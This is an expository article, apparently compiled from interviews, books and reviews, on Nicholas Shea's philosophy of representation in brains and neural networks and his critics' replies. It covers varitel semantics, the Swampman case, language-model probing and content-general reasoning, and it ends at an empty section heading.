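# Nicholas Shea's public talks and interviews on representation in brains and neural networks

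## The question Shea addresses and where Shea has discussed it in public

In philosophy and cognitive science, a representation is an internal state of an animal, person or machine that stands for something and guides behaviour by doing so. Psychologists and neuroscientists routinely explain what an animal does by saying that a state of its brain is about, for example, a piece of cheese at the end of a corridor, and they explain its mistakes by saying that the state was wrong. But a brain is a physical object, and nothing in the physics of a firing cell points to the cheese. In his books, papers and recorded talks, Nicholas Shea, a philosopher at the Institute of Philosophy, University of London, asks how a physical state can be about something and how it can be wrong about it.

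### A rat's map and how it can be wrong

Suppose a rat has learned its way around a plus-shaped maze with arms running north, east, south and west. A curtain surrounds the maze, so the only landmark is a white card hanging on the north side. Food always lies at the end of the east arm, and after some days the rat runs straight there. Then, while the rat is out of the room, the experimenter moves the card a quarter-turn clockwise, to the east side, and leaves the food where it was. The rat still takes its bearings from the card, so it runs to the south arm, a quarter-turn clockwise from the card, and finds no food.

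The rat's hippocampus, a brain region important for memory and navigation, contains place cells, each of which fires when the animal is in one particular location. According to teaching slides from UC San Diego, the researchers who discovered these cells assumed that they steer the animal, since it could not navigate successfully without them. Together, the cells work rather like a map. The locations where they fire often shift with landmarks, so once the card has moved, cells that used to fire in the east arm may fire in the south one.

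Philosophers distinguish the vehicle of a representation from its content. The vehicle is the physical state, here a pattern of firing that an electrode could record. The content is what the vehicle represents about the world, in this case roughly "this is the arm with the food", and it can be true or false. That content was true on the morning before the card moved. On the run afterwards, the same cells could fire in the same pattern with the same content, which was now false. Philosophers call this misrepresentation. An electrode in the hippocampus would not detect it, because the difference between the two runs is in how the firing relates to the maze.

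Content of this kind helps explain the rat's behaviour. The rat ran down the south arm because its map showed food there, and it went hungry because the map was wrong. A complete account of nerve and muscle would predict the same movements, but it would leave out why following this map had usually led the rat to food. Shea's book approaches content through the part it plays in explaining what a system does, according to the summary at New Books Network's *Nicholas Shea, "Representation in Cognitive Science" (Oxford UP, 2018)*.

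It is surprisingly hard to say what gives the map its content. The simplest causal proposal, that an internal state represents whatever regularly causes it, as smoke is a sign of fire, cannot account for the rat's error. The cells in the example fire in the east arm when the card hangs to the north, and in the south arm when the card hangs to the east, so the proposal makes their content "east arm with the card north, or south arm with the card east". That content was true on both runs. This is known as the disjunction problem. Tree rings illustrate the same difficulty, because they carry information about a tree's age, but if a drought year leaves no ring, the mistake is made by the person counting, not the tree.

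Correlation alone also does not determine what a place cell represents. The cell's firing correlates with the rat's location, but also with the angle to the card, the distance to the curtain and the image on the rat's retina.

A paper map has neither problem, because mapmakers and readers share conventions that fix what each mark stands for. The rat's brain has no mapmaker, and imagining a small reader inside the brain who consults the map would leave unexplained how that reader's own states get their meaning. Philosophers who want to avoid this circularity look for a naturalistic theory of content, which explains meaning through things such as causes, correlations and biological functions, without an interpreter.

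### The same question about deep neural networks

A deep neural network is a program with many layers of simple units, which loosely resemble neurons. Each unit takes in numbers x₁ to xₙ from the layer below, multiplies each by a connection strength, or weight, adds the results and a constant, and passes the total through a fixed function. Its activity is therefore f(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b). The weights start random, so an untrained network gives a photograph of a dog a meaningless label. Engineers train the network on many photographs with correct labels. The training program computes the loss L, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from those labels. It then works backwards through the layers to calculate how L would change if each weight changed slightly, and moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers L. Each weight w becomes w − η·∂L/∂w, where η sets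 the size of the step. After many rounds, the network can label photographs that were not in the training set. Training for a large language model works the same way on text, with the next piece of text in place of the label. Developers usually then train the model further to answer questions and carry out tasks.

Engineers choose a neural network's data, architecture and loss function, and training adjusts the rest, so nobody decides what the units in the middle layers should represent. Researchers who look inside a trained network may find a pattern of activity that appears whenever a photograph shows a dog, but this doesn't establish that the pattern represents dogs. Suppose that most dogs in the training photographs were standing on grass, and that the network now labels a sheep in a meadow "dog". The label is wrong, but the inner pattern could be either a false representation of a dog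 or an accurate representation of something furry on grass, which later layers use to produce the wrong label. The engineer can read every weight and activity level, which no neuroscientist can do for a rat, but can't tell from these values alone which interpretation is correct.

Comparisons between networks and brains make the question more pressing for neuroscience. The episode notes collected on the page for *BI 166 Nick Enfield*, from the neuroscience and AI podcast Brain Inspired, describe how researchers matched activity in networks that were good at naming objects in images to activity in the brain areas that do the same job. Researchers later found a similar likeness between language models and human brains in predicting upcoming words. These likenesses are between patterns of activity, that is, between vehicles. Whether networks and brains also share content depends on what gives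 either of them content.

Neuroscientists disagree about what "representation" means. The Transmitter's *What do neuroscientists mean when they use the term 'representation'?* introduces a panel on what, if anything, researchers should do about the term's unclear and confusing use across the brain and mind sciences. The panellists included the philosophers Frances Egan, Edouard Machery and Rosa Cao and the neuroscientist John Krakauer. Some researchers would drop the notion. Brain Inspired's *All Episodes* page describes Romain Brette's book *The Brain, in Theory* as flatly denying that brains encode information in representations. Researchers also disagree about computation. In December 2026, The Transmitter's *Brains aren't computational machines, so what are they?* announced a debate between the neuroscientists Luiz Pessoa and Xaq Pitkow and the philosopher Luis Favela on whether, and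 how, brains "compute" cognition. Shea would keep the notion of representation, and has spent much of his career trying to say exactly what it is.

### Shea's two main books

According to the University of Oxford's *Nicholas Shea* page, Shea took a first degree in mathematics, practised as a barrister in intellectual property litigation, and holds a doctorate in philosophy from King's College London. The publications listed there begin with work on Ruth Millikan, an American philosopher who explained content through biological function and was the subject of Shea's short book *On Millikan* (2004). "Content and Its Vehicles in Connectionist Systems" (2007) is about what the states of artificial neural networks represent, and appeared some years before deep networks came to dominate AI research. Other papers are about whether genes carry representations from one generation to the next, or about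 metacognition, the monitoring of one's own thinking. Shea wrote several of these with psychologists and neuroscientists, including Cecilia Heyes and Chris Frith.

*Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), which Oxford University Press made free to read, sets out Shea's general theory, varitel semantics. It deals with subpersonal states, which are states of parts of a system, such as the rat's place cells, that the animal or person need not be aware of. The theory derives content from a task function together with an exploitable relation. A task function is an outcome that a system produces robustly and that natural selection or learning from feedback has stabilised, as reaching food might be for the rat. An exploitable relation is a correlation or a match of structure between internal states and the world that the system can use in performing that function. The word "varitel" reflects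 Shea's view that content comes in more than one variety, so a single formula need not fit every case.

*Concepts at the Interface* (2024) is about deliberate thought. For Shea, a concept is a reusable mental label that a thinker can combine with others and that gives access to stored, more specialised information. Someone who reads a note saying that the food is now in the south arm can combine two familiar concepts in a new way and walk to the right place without practice, whereas the rat in the example had to learn by running the maze. The concept of food also gives the reader access to much stored knowledge about how food looks and smells. The main question Shea has raised about AI is how far an artificial network resembles the rat and how far it resembles the reader of the note. "Moving Beyond Content-Specific Computation in Artificial Neural Networks", published in *Mind & Language*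 in the years between the two books, addresses this question.

### Interviews and lectures

The earliest of the recorded interviews is from June 2019, when Carrie Figdor, a philosopher at the University of Iowa, spoke with Shea for New Books Network about the 2018 book. They discussed the content of subpersonal states and how varitel semantics compares with its rivals, both of which belong to the first half of Shea's work.

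Shea next lectured on 26 March 2023, at a two-day conference at New York University that Ned Block, David Chalmers and Raphaël Millière organised. New York University's *The Philosophy of Deep Learning* gives the lecture's title as "The Importance of Logical Reasoning and Its Emergence in Deep Neural Networks" and links to a video. Its slot in the programme was an hour and ten minutes, longer than that of the Stanford interview the following year. The organisers largely set aside AI ethics and safety in favour of questions from cognitive science, including what kinds of representation can be ascribed to artificial networks and whether a language model could genuinely understand language. A symposium the previous afternoon covered representation in deep learning systems. Millière spoke directly after Shea, on compositionality, the way the meaning of a complex thought or sentence depends on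 the meanings of its parts. Shea gave the lecture twelve days after OpenAI released GPT-4, when philosophers had had little time to study what it could do.

On 7 June 2024 the Stanford Psychology Podcast released episode 133, "Nicholas Shea: Concepts in Humans, Animals and Machines", a 42-minute conversation between Shea and a host named in the notes only as Joseph. They discuss two ways of thinking about concepts and apply them to human adults, babies, other animals and artificial neural networks. The episode notes list four of Shea's works as references: the 2018 book, the *Mind & Language* paper, "Concepts as Plug & Play Devices", and a 2015 chapter on telling top-down from bottom-up effects in perception. Neither this episode's page nor the New Books Network page has a transcript, so the written works are the better guide to Shea's exact wording on a disputed point. The University of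 Oxford page links to free copies of all four.

Shea gave the most recent of these interviews in June 2025 on Growth Mindset Psychology, a podcast for general listeners. That interview, too, covered what artificial networks lack.

No interview with Shea appears in episode listings covering most of the archive of *Brain Inspired*, Paul Middlebrooks's podcast, which has devoted several episodes to representation. The show notes for episode 060, a conversation with the philosopher Michael Rescorla about mental representation, list Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* among the books mentioned. Eric Shea-Brown, the guest on episode 178, is a different person, a theoretical neuroscientist at the University of Washington.

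## What makes an internal state a representation, according to Shea and Shea's critics

In January 2021 Shea took up the question for general readers in *What is "representation" in the human brain and AI systems?* (2021), a post on Oxford University Press's blog. It discussed the brain and GPT-3, an early large language model that could finish a paragraph of Jane Austen in the same style. Shea asked what such a model keeps track of internally, and noted that neuroscientists ask the same about brains. In Shea's view, an answer must involve internal states that stand in useful relations to things in the environment, processing that relies on those relations, and a function that the processing serves. Shea credited the link with biological function to Millikan and two other philosophers, David Papineau and Karen Neander. Varitel semantics, which Shea had presented in the 2019 interview for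 New Books Network, has much the same elements.

### Task functions

Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) gives exact conditions for the two parts of a task function, robustness and stabilisation. An outcome is robust if the system produces it in response to a range of inputs and in a range of relevant conditions. For example, a squirrel raiding a bird feeder crawls along a thin branch, regains its balance in the wind, gets past the "squirrel-proof" collar and still reaches the nuts. A ball that shakes itself to the bottom of a shallow crater can also start from many places, but its outcome isn't robust in this sense because nothing the ball does depends on any input.

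An outcome is stabilised if the system produces it now partly because of what that outcome led to in the past. Shea counts natural selection, learning from feedback, and contribution to an individual organism's survival as stabilising processes. All three apply to a mountain chickadee that returns to food it has hidden. Selection favoured birds that could do this, finding food reinforced the habit in this bird, and the food kept the bird alive. The philosopher Larry Wright had proposed, more generally, that a thing has a function if it is there because of what it does. But this would also give a function to a gas hose that keeps leaking because the gas poisons everyone who comes near enough to mend it.

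Shea argues that robustness and stabilisation tend to occur together because selection and learning often make useful outcomes more robust, and internal states that track the world are a good way to achieve this. Robustness and stabilisation together also give a standard of success and failure. Deliberate design can take the place of stabilisation, but a designer's intentions already have content, so design cannot explain where content originally comes from.

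### Correlation and matching structure

The simpler exploitable relation is correlation. An internal item a in state F carries correlational information about a thing b being in state G if

P(Gb | Fa) ≠ P(Gb),

that is, if the probability of the condition in the world, given the internal state, differs from its base rate. For the correlation to be exploitable, Shea adds, the internal state must raise the probability throughout some region, or lower it throughout, for a single reason. Suppose someone falls ill after eating meat with a particular green tinge, which came from a bacterium, and then avoids leaves of the same shade. If the shade happens to indicate a plant toxin in leaves, the avoidance works, but only by luck, since the bacterium has nothing to do with the toxin.

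Even exploitable correlations are far too common to determine content alone. Shea therefore requires the correlation to help explain causally, without relying on a further correlation, how the system came to perform its task functions and how it performs them robustly. For example, when a small dark object passes, cells in a frog's retina fire and the frog shoots out its tongue. The cells' correlation with small dark objects explains how frogs got fed only if we add that such objects were usually edible insects. The cells represent flying food because their correlation with it explains the feeding without that added fact.

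The other exploitable relation is a match of structure. Place cells in a resting rat fire in sequences that correspond to routes, and cells for neighbouring places tend to set each other off. If the rat picks the shortest sequence and follows it, it is using a relation between cells as a stand-in for nearness between places. In Shea's definition, a mapping f takes each cell v to a place, and a relation V holds between two cells exactly when a relation H holds between the two places:

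V(vᵢ, vⱼ) ↔ H(f(vᵢ), f(vⱼ)).

Matches of this sort are also easy to find. Shea remarks that, under some mapping, the pebbles on Horse Guards Parade in London already matched the towns and rivers of India before the colonial Survey of India drew its maps. The maps were an achievement because people could easily read distances off them. So Shea requires that the system's own processing respond to V, that H matter to its task functions, and that the match help explain how it performs them. Vervet monkeys have different alarm calls for eagles, leopards and snakes. One could rank the calls by how far above the ground each predator is usually found, but no monkey uses the ranking, so it represents nothing.

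Whether rats use the match between cells and places is less certain. The philosopher Elisabeth Camp pointed out that a rat might just keep a list of pairs of places it has moved between. In his reply to the book's reviewers (2022), also titled *Representation in Cognitive Science*, Shea agreed that such a list would not support his claim about place cells. He also conceded to another reviewer, the neuroscientist John Krakauer, that there is not yet conclusive evidence that these sequences drive navigation.

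### An invented example

Suppose a network learns to label photographs "dog" or "no dog" from a set of 1,000, of which 300 show a dog. After training, one hidden unit (a unit between the input and output layers) is active on 300 photographs, 270 with a dog and 30 without. The later layers produce the label "dog" when the unit is active and "no dog" when it is inactive, so the network labels 940 photographs correctly. The unit carries correlational information about dogs because the probability of a dog is 0.9 when the unit is active, compared with a base rate of 0.3.

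But the unit also carries information about grass. Four hundred of the photographs show grass, as do 240 of the 300 that activate the unit, so the unit's activity raises the probability of grass from 0.4 to 0.8. Its strongest correlation is with the pixels, which determine its activity by fixed arithmetic. When the unit is active, the probability that the pixels form one of the patterns that activate it is therefore 1. If the strongest correlation determined content, the unit would represent those pixel patterns and could never be wrong.

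On Shea's account, the state represents the dog rather than the grass because its correlation with dogs more directly explains the network's success at the task. Training kept these weights because they led to correct labels, and the label "dog" is correct when there is a dog. The correlation with grass explains the correct labels only with the added fact that dogs in this collection often stood on grass. Shea also offers a practical test, which he admits is fallible, of imagining one correlation strengthened and considering how much more often the system would succeed.

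| What the photograph shows | Base rate | Probability when the unit is active | Correct labels if the unit tracked it perfectly |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dog | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1,000 |
| Grass | 0.4 | 0.8 | 780 |

A unit that tracked grass perfectly would make the network miss 60 dogs and find 160 that weren't there.

If a photograph of a sheep in a meadow later activates the unit, the unit still represents a dog, because its content comes from what made the network successful in training, not from what activates it today. The representation is false, which explains why the network gives the wrong label. It would be true if its content were "dog or sheep in a meadow", but the unit doesn't have that content because activity caused by sheep never helped to produce a correct label.

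The answer depends on how the rest of the network uses the unit. If later layers had combined it with a second unit that responded to fur, "grass" might have been the better reading. Shea discusses a similar case using ALCOVE, a small network from 1992, which he supposes has learned to sort objects into two boxes by category. Each node in its middle layer correlates with a particular object and with that object's category. The practical test doesn't distinguish between these two readings, because confusing two objects of the same category does no harm. Shea concludes that the node represents the particular object, because the network gets from features to category by way of individual objects, and the other reading leaves that step out. He accepts that in some simple systems nothing fully determines the content.

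### Training histories and Swampman

In Shea's account, ALCOVE has task functions because training keeps connection weights that lead to correct sorting and replaces those that lead to wrong sorting. This is learning from feedback, so a machine can have content without an evolutionary past. The correlations can develop while the network learns the task, so they need not exist before training.

A theory that relies on history has an odd consequence, which philosophers discuss using Donald Davidson's "Swampman" thought experiment. Lightning strikes a swamp and by chance produces a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of a person, which walks and talks like the original but has no past. Shea accepts that the subpersonal states of such a creature would at first represent nothing. He imagines two swamp monkeys, one disposed to grasp the grapes it sees and the other to grasp 15 degrees to their right.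 When they are created, nothing makes one right and the other wrong, so there is no success or failure for content to explain. After grasping grapes has fed the first monkey for a while and reinforced its habit, its states begin to have content. On older theories that ground content in evolution alone, its states would have no content even after a long life of learning.

A network whose weights matched those of a trained classifier by chance would be in Swampman's position. It would label photographs just as well, but on Shea's account its units would represent nothing until feedback began to shape what it did. Many readers will find this hard to accept, since an engineer could find no difference between the two networks. Shea gives such intuitions little weight and judges a theory by whether the contents it assigns help explain behaviour.

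### Is content only a gloss?

Frances Egan doubts that the content of a system's internal states explains what the system does. She thinks the explanation lies in the mechanism, the mathematical function it computes and the environment in which computing that function is useful. In her view, saying that a state is about dogs adds a gloss that helps people see how the computation bears on a task they care about. The dog classifier supports her view. An engineer could describe how each scene produces pixels, how the pixels activate the unit and how the unit produces the label. That description, together with a list of which photographs show dogs, accounts for all 940 correct labels and all 60 errors, and adding that the unit represents a dog predicts nothing more.

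In an earlier set of replies, also titled *Representation in Cognitive Science*, Shea (2019) identified two charges in Egan's review: that his theory has a pragmatic element he had not recognised, and that it gives content no explanatory role. In The Brains Blog's *Author's Reply to Mazviita Chirimuuta*, Egan writes that her "deflationary" account does justice to both the scientific and the everyday picture of the mind, and that she rejects parts of the philosophical orthodoxy that mixes the two. She does not propose that scientists stop talking about representation.

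Shea replies to each charge in his 2018 book. On the pragmatic element, he says that content depends on what caused an outcome to become stable and robust, and that these causes exist whether or not anyone is interested in them. If causal explanation is relative to interests, then every science has the same problem. On explanatory work, Shea grants that a purely causal account is always available. But that account follows each route from input to outcome separately, so it misses what the routes have in common, which is something in the world. For example, thousands of different pixel patterns lead to the same label because they come from dogs. Where there is no such common factor, Shea denies that there is representation. A rifle's firing pin moves when the trigger moves, and saying that the pin represents a pulled trigger adds nothing to the causal account.

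This answers the pragmatic charge better than the charge of idleness. Egan could agree that the correlation with dogs is real and unites the cases, and still hold that the correlation provides the whole explanation.

In *What Is a Theory of Neural Representation For?*, Richmond questions Shea's starting point, arguing that philosophers don't need to define representation before they can understand how it contributes to science. Someone who found a computer on a beach would probably treat its voltages as 1s and 0s and its circuits as logic gates, because this suggests which models of the machine to try. Doing so would help whether or not the voltages really stood for anything. On Richmond's view, talk of representation could help neuroscientists in the same way.

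### Do scientists know what they mean by the word?

The philosophers Luis Favela and Edouard Machery surveyed researchers from a range of disciplines. They found that neuroscientists and psychologists seem uncertain about what brain activity counts as representation, a result they restate in *Reply to Inês Hipólito*. They concluded that researchers use the term in a confused and unclear way. According to the transcript of the June 2025 panel at The Transmitter (2025), Favela and Machery later argued that loose use might be acceptable because it may help people in different disciplines talk to one another. Egan, Krakauer and Rosa Cao each wrote a response.

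Shea never claimed to be reporting what scientists mean by "representation", so the survey doesn't refute him. When the philosopher Robert Rupert objected that much of cognitive science does not set out to explain success and failure, Shea answered that it is for the theorist to work out which behaviours count as successes, and that scientists are not the authority on this. But Shea also takes the success of representational explanation in the sciences as strong evidence that representations exist. The survey makes that evidence less secure, because if researchers can't agree on when the word applies, it is harder to be sure that those successes all involve the same thing.

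Krakauer's main objection is that Shea's theory counts too much as representation. He holds that a real representation requires a model that the system can use independently of its current input, as a person does when planning a journey at home. Shea replied that this confuses how we can tell that a system has representations with what makes it have them. By analogy, physicists need general relativity to explain Mercury's orbit but not the flight of a cannonball, yet the structures that relativity describes exist on Earth too. The disagreement matters for AI because an image classifier that goes directly from pixels to label can have representations by Shea's standard but has none by Krakauer's. Shea admits that content explains little in some of the simplest cases, which is where Egan's view is most persuasive.

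### Representations in language models

Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) made an early case for representation in language models in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* They argued that the models meet five conditions taken from rival theories: their internal states carry information about the world, affect the output, support familiar patterns of reasoning, mirror the structure of what they represent, and arise from a process of selection, namely training.

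One of Goldstein and Levinstein's main examples is Othello-GPT, a model trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without the rules or any picture of the board. Researchers trained a probe, a separate small program, to read the state of each square from the model's internal activity, and it was wrong only 1.7% of the time. This could be mere correlation, since, as Goldstein and Levinstein note, the activity might just preserve the list of moves, from which a powerful enough probe could compute the board. Researchers can check by altering the activity that seems to stand for a square and seeing whether the model's next moves change to match. Goldstein and Levinstein conclude from such experiments that models do use these internal states. The case fits Shea's account well. Which moves are legal depends on which squares are occupied and by whom, so a state that tracks the board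 would directly explain the model's success at predicting legal moves.

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, argues against the view that these models work entirely by memorisation and a kind of table look-up. Yetman gives four conditions that are together sufficient for a state to represent a feature. The state carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a part in the mechanism behind that behaviour. Yetman measures information by how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

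I(X, Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y),

where H is entropy, the average surprise at a variable's value. In the invented classifier, the hidden unit carries about 0.56 bits of information about dogs and 0.21 about grass. Both are above zero, so here too the other conditions have to rule grass out.

Unlike Shea, Yetman does not tie representation to success. Someone who always holds a map of Toronto upside down will reliably get lost but is still using a map. This example has less force against Shea's theory, which is based on a system's history. On his account, a system that learned to navigate successfully and was then damaged could fail every time while its states kept their content. The two views differ on whether a system that has never succeeded at anything can have representations, but every language model in use has succeeded at something.

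In July 2026, Landau and Keren applied these ideas in *The Concept of Representation in ML* to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, a 2024 proposal that large models grow more alike internally because they all approximate the same underlying reality. The evidence for it is that different models increasingly agree on which pairs of inputs are similar. Landau and Keren object that such agreement can't show what any internal state represents, for the same reason that correlation can't. They also cite a 2026 paper by Gröger and colleagues, who showed that chance correlations become more common as models grow, and that many of the reported similarities disappear after correcting for this.

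Landau and Keren use Shea's answer to Swampman to argue that language models could acquire content through training without having evolved. They also say Shea emphasizes the "downstream consumers" of a representation, which is not quite right, since Shea's 2018 book deliberately avoids relying on a special consumer to fix content. Their practical advice, which doesn't depend on this point, is that researchers who want to know what a model represents should find out which internal states it uses for a particular task, and how.

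It isn't obvious which task that should be for a language model. Training has usually stabilised at least two kinds of outcome, correct predictions of text and answers that people rate highly, and Shea's theory allows a system to have task functions that conflict. A state that helps predict what people write about Paris might represent Paris or only a pattern in sentences about it. Yetman deliberately leaves that question open.

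## What Shea says basic deep networks lack

By Shea's standard, even a simple image classifier can have representations, so whatever it lacks compared with a person must be something else. The traditional complaint, which Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn made in 1988, is that a neural network's representations are not built from recombinable parts the way sentences are built from words. In *Moving beyond content-specific computation in artificial neural networks*, Shea (2021) agrees that this structure matters but finds a deeper difference in how a system gets from one representation to the next.

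### A learned link and a general rule

Suppose a network learns to respond to photographs of dogs with the word "barks". Training adjusts its weights until the activity those photographs cause leads to that output, which is correct because dogs do bark. This doesn't train the network to respond correctly to cows. To get "moos", engineers have to train it again, using photographs of cows labelled with the correct answer.

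Now suppose someone tells a reasoner that all wugs are blick, and that this is a wug. The reasoner concludes that this is blick, without having met a wug or knowing what "blick" means. The inference has the form

All F are G; a is F; therefore a is G.

If the premises are true, so is the conclusion, whatever F, G and a stand for. Practice with wugs therefore could not make the step more reliable. The reasoner only has to understand "all" and keep both premises in mind. The first premise gives in one sentence the kind of information that the network had to extract from many photographs.

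Shea calls the step from dogs to barking content-specific and the step about wugs content-general, or "non-content-specific" in the earlier paper. In *Concepts at the Interface*, Shea (2024) defines both in terms of faithfulness to content. In cases like these, a step is faithful if its output is likely to be true when its inputs are. The faithfulness of a content-specific step depends on the content of terms like "dog" and "barks", while that of a content-general step depends at most on "broadly-logical" terms, such as "all", "and" and "if … then". Replacing "dog" with "parrot" in the first step gives the false result that parrots bark, but replacing "wug" with "parrot" in the second leaves the inference as good as before.

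The difference is one of degree. If every K so far has been P, we can infer that the next K will be P. This inference works for most everyday predicates, though philosophers have invented some for which it fails. Children can roughly add the numbers of objects in two large arrays, whatever the objects are, but their method works only because it operates on quantities.

In Shea's view, the dog step is direct, not a wug step with an unspoken premise, "all dogs bark". He builds on the philosopher Wilfrid Sellars's point that people go straight from "it is raining" to "the streets will be wet". If the link is direct, no internal state represents that dogs bark. The system has that information only as a tendency to go from one state to another, so it can't use it as a premise in other reasoning.

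A reading experiment by Lea, Mulligan and Walton, which Shea cites, suggests that people make both kinds of step. In one story, Nathan can't give his speech if he arrives after the food is served, and he gets back halfway through the meal. Readers slowed down at a later compliment on his speech, a sign that they had noticed the conflict, but not when the "if" sentence was ten sentences back and they had no reminder of it. In another story, an angry husband threw a delicate porcelain vase at a wall. Readers slowed down at a later mention of the intact vase, although the story never stated that such vases break. This fits Shea's distinction, but the readers could also have recalled that porcelain is fragile.

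### What a basic network does well

Shea calls a deep network "basic" if it has been trained to give suitable outputs to a range of inputs and has no further machinery. Such a network is a large collection of content-specific steps, because knowing which images should be labelled "train" doesn't help in deciding which should be labelled "cherry". Shea calls it a significant discovery that a single set of weights could hold hundreds or thousands of these steps. Training takes a lot of data and computing time, but afterwards the network produces outputs quickly, without searching through possibilities.

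The steps between a network's inner layers also tend to be specific. Shea describes an analysis by Olah and colleagues (2020) of InceptionV1, an image classifier. Some of its units detect fur facing left or right. These feed into units that detect dog heads facing left or right, which feed into units that detect dog heads facing either way. This chain is of little use for recognising other things, such as trains.

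Shea says the distinction applies to the representations that explain how a network performs its task, which are patterns of activity across a whole layer. At that level, one pattern leads to "train" and another to "cherry", with no common principle. Every unit does the same kind of sum whatever the picture shows, which can look like general computation, but the sums are part of how the network implements these steps, as is the logic of the computer that runs it. Some image networks also apply the same weights at every position in a picture, but those weights may still treat one pattern of edges quite differently from another.

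Shea thinks that basic networks are probably a good model of some things people do automatically, such as recognising a cat at a glance. People have plenty of experience with these tasks, which change little, and the layers of trained image networks resemble stages of the human visual system. Shea's book adds evidence that people have two ways of sorting things into categories. They can apply an explicit rule, for example that a "flug" has long legs and no spots, or they can learn from feedback to weigh many features at once, and so come to recognise a "dax". Doing a second demanding task at the same time interferes with using the rule but has little effect on learning to weigh many features, whereas switching the response keys impairs that learning. People who weigh many features also can't always report accurately which ones they used. Basic networks resemble people who categorise in this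 second way.

A basic deep network stores everything it learns in the same weights, so learning something new can wipe out what it learned before, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Shea suggests that critical periods, the limited times in human development when some kinds of learning come easily, may protect the brain from this.

A second problem arises when the right response depends on the past. The psychologist Charles Gallistel and his co-author Adam King pointed out that an animal's best move may depend on something it saw days ago. For example, it might need to turn left at a lone pine because it saw nearly ripe fruit elsewhere. A system that has learned only responses needs one ready for every possible history. If it could make any of k observations at each of n steps, there are kⁿ histories, so ten possible observations a day for a week give ten million. A system that records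 the fruit in a separate memory, and checks the record when it reaches the pine, doesn't need to prepare for every history. Shea doesn't regard the argument as decisive, because some networks had already handled long inputs better than it would suggest. His example was GPT-3, which could pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt.

### Networks with an added memory

Between 2016 and 2019, researchers built networks with a separate memory. These systems are now history, but Shea's 2021 argument relies heavily on them. In one group, known as episodic deep reinforcement learning, a program learned to play video games and stored a record of each screen it met, the action it took and the reward that followed. Faced with a new screen, it looked up similar ones and estimated the value of an action a as

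V(a) = (s₁R₁ + … + sₙRₙ) / (s₁ + … + sₙ),

where Rᵢ is the reward that followed action a on the i-th remembered screen, and sᵢ is that screen's similarity to the present one. Suppose the program finds three similar screens on which it jumped. It went on to win from the first and third (R = 1) and to lose from the second (R = 0), and their similarities to the new screen are 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2. The estimated value of jumping is then 1.0/1.5, or about 0.67.

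Shea argues that such a program combines both styles of computation. A deep network learned, in content-specific steps, to turn the pixels into a more useful description of the screen. The program then calculated similarity and value in the same way for every memory. It could learn from a single experience, because adding a memory didn't change the network's weights. But each decision took more computation as memories accumulated.

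But the similarity calculation is less general than the wug inference. It gives good estimates only if similar screens tend to lead to similar rewards, which depends on the game and on how the network represents the screens. By the definition in Shea's later book, it belongs nearer the middle of the scale, along with the children's rough addition.

Adding a memory doesn't guarantee general computation either. The LSTM, a 1997 network design, keeps a temporary record of earlier inputs, but Shea notes that it uses this record as just one more input to its learned responses. His main example of a system that went further was the differentiable neural computer of Graves and colleagues (2016), a network that could write to an external store and read from it. In 2021 Chen and colleagues reported that such a system could learn to tell who played a given role in a story, even when the answer went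 against correlations in its training data. Training can therefore produce general steps that no engineer wrote in, and Shea's claim about what basic networks lack doesn't extend to all neural networks.

### Concepts as plug-and-play devices

People can do both kinds of computation, and in Shea's view concepts connect the two. Shea's book uses the slogan "plug-and-play" for how these mental labels work. A thinker combines concepts in working memory, the small store of information a person can keep active and manipulate at one time, and the concepts call up specialised knowledge from elsewhere in the mind.

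Shea asks the reader to imagine a skiing crab in a graduation gown. Few people will have thought of this before, but the concepts fit together at once, and each contributes images and assumptions. The reader can then work out details that weren't in the description, such as what the crab is doing with its claws and whether the gown is flapping. These details come from simulation, in which the mind runs its systems for perception, movement and emotion without a real crab to respond to. Shea calls the place where the results come together the "cognitive playground".

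Simulation can also answer practical questions. Someone who wonders whether a chair will fit in the car may imagine turning it to various angles and conclude that it won't. The question and the answer consist of concepts, but the steps between them are content-specific and involve images of the chair. People can also go directly from one conceptual thought to another, such as from "Cyrus is a dog" to "Cyrus barks".

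Experiments by Solomon and Barsalou suggest that these two routes differ. Participants saw pairs of words and had to decide whether the second named a part of the first, as in "horse, mane". They quickly rejected unrelated pairs such as "pliers, river", but took longer over related ones such as "donkey, mule". Using brain imaging, Kan and colleagues found activity in perceptual areas only in the difficult cases. Shea infers that people rely on quick links between concepts and turn to imagery only when those links aren't enough.

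In *Concepts at the Interface*, a review with the same title as the book, Machery (2026) asks what ties a label to its store of knowledge. The concept of a cat may call up an image on one occasion and a list of typical features on another, so the tie can only be a tendency to call up any of several things. But thinking about cats can also make someone think about poetry. If that counts, a concept is a label for almost everything the person knows. Machery argues that Shea can't simply exclude poetry on the ground that it isn't about cats, because it is unclear what would make a motor program, say for stroking a cat, "about" cats.

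Shea's 2018 theory suggests a reply, since it holds that subpersonal states get their content from the part they play in successful behaviour. But on that theory the motor program might be about a small moving body rather than a cat, and Shea's 2024 book leaves open how concepts get their content.

Machery also raises an objection about the wug inference, which works only if "wug" is the same concept in both premises. According to Shea, two uses of a label count as the same concept if they connect to the same lasting body of information. Machery points out that reasoning by form alone needs the symbols themselves to match, whatever they connect to. Shea suggested to him that a concept might keep the same physical form throughout one episode of reasoning and take a different form in the next. Machery wonders why a label that can stay the same within an episode can't also stay the same across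 episodes.

General rules also raise the frame problem. A rule that applies to any subject doesn't help a person choose which of the thousands of things they know to apply it to. A network with learned links largely avoids this problem because training has settled what leads to what, but it needs a suitable response for every situation. Shea argues that concepts help with both problems. A thinker can use them to run simulations in several specialised systems, each with its own built-in assumptions about what matters, and then reason about the results.

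Machery doubts that this solves the frame problem. If a concept connects to only a few systems, the thinker will miss relevant facts stored elsewhere, and if it connects to nearly all of them, it no longer works as a label. Shea could accept that some relevant facts will be missed, because he claims only that simulation approximates a search of everything a person knows, and people do often overlook relevant facts. He has more trouble with Machery's further point that similarity and relevance are different. On Shea's account, concepts can change which items a specialised system treats as similar, but to make the right changes, a thinker apparently has to know already what is relevant.

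### Do concepts have to mediate?

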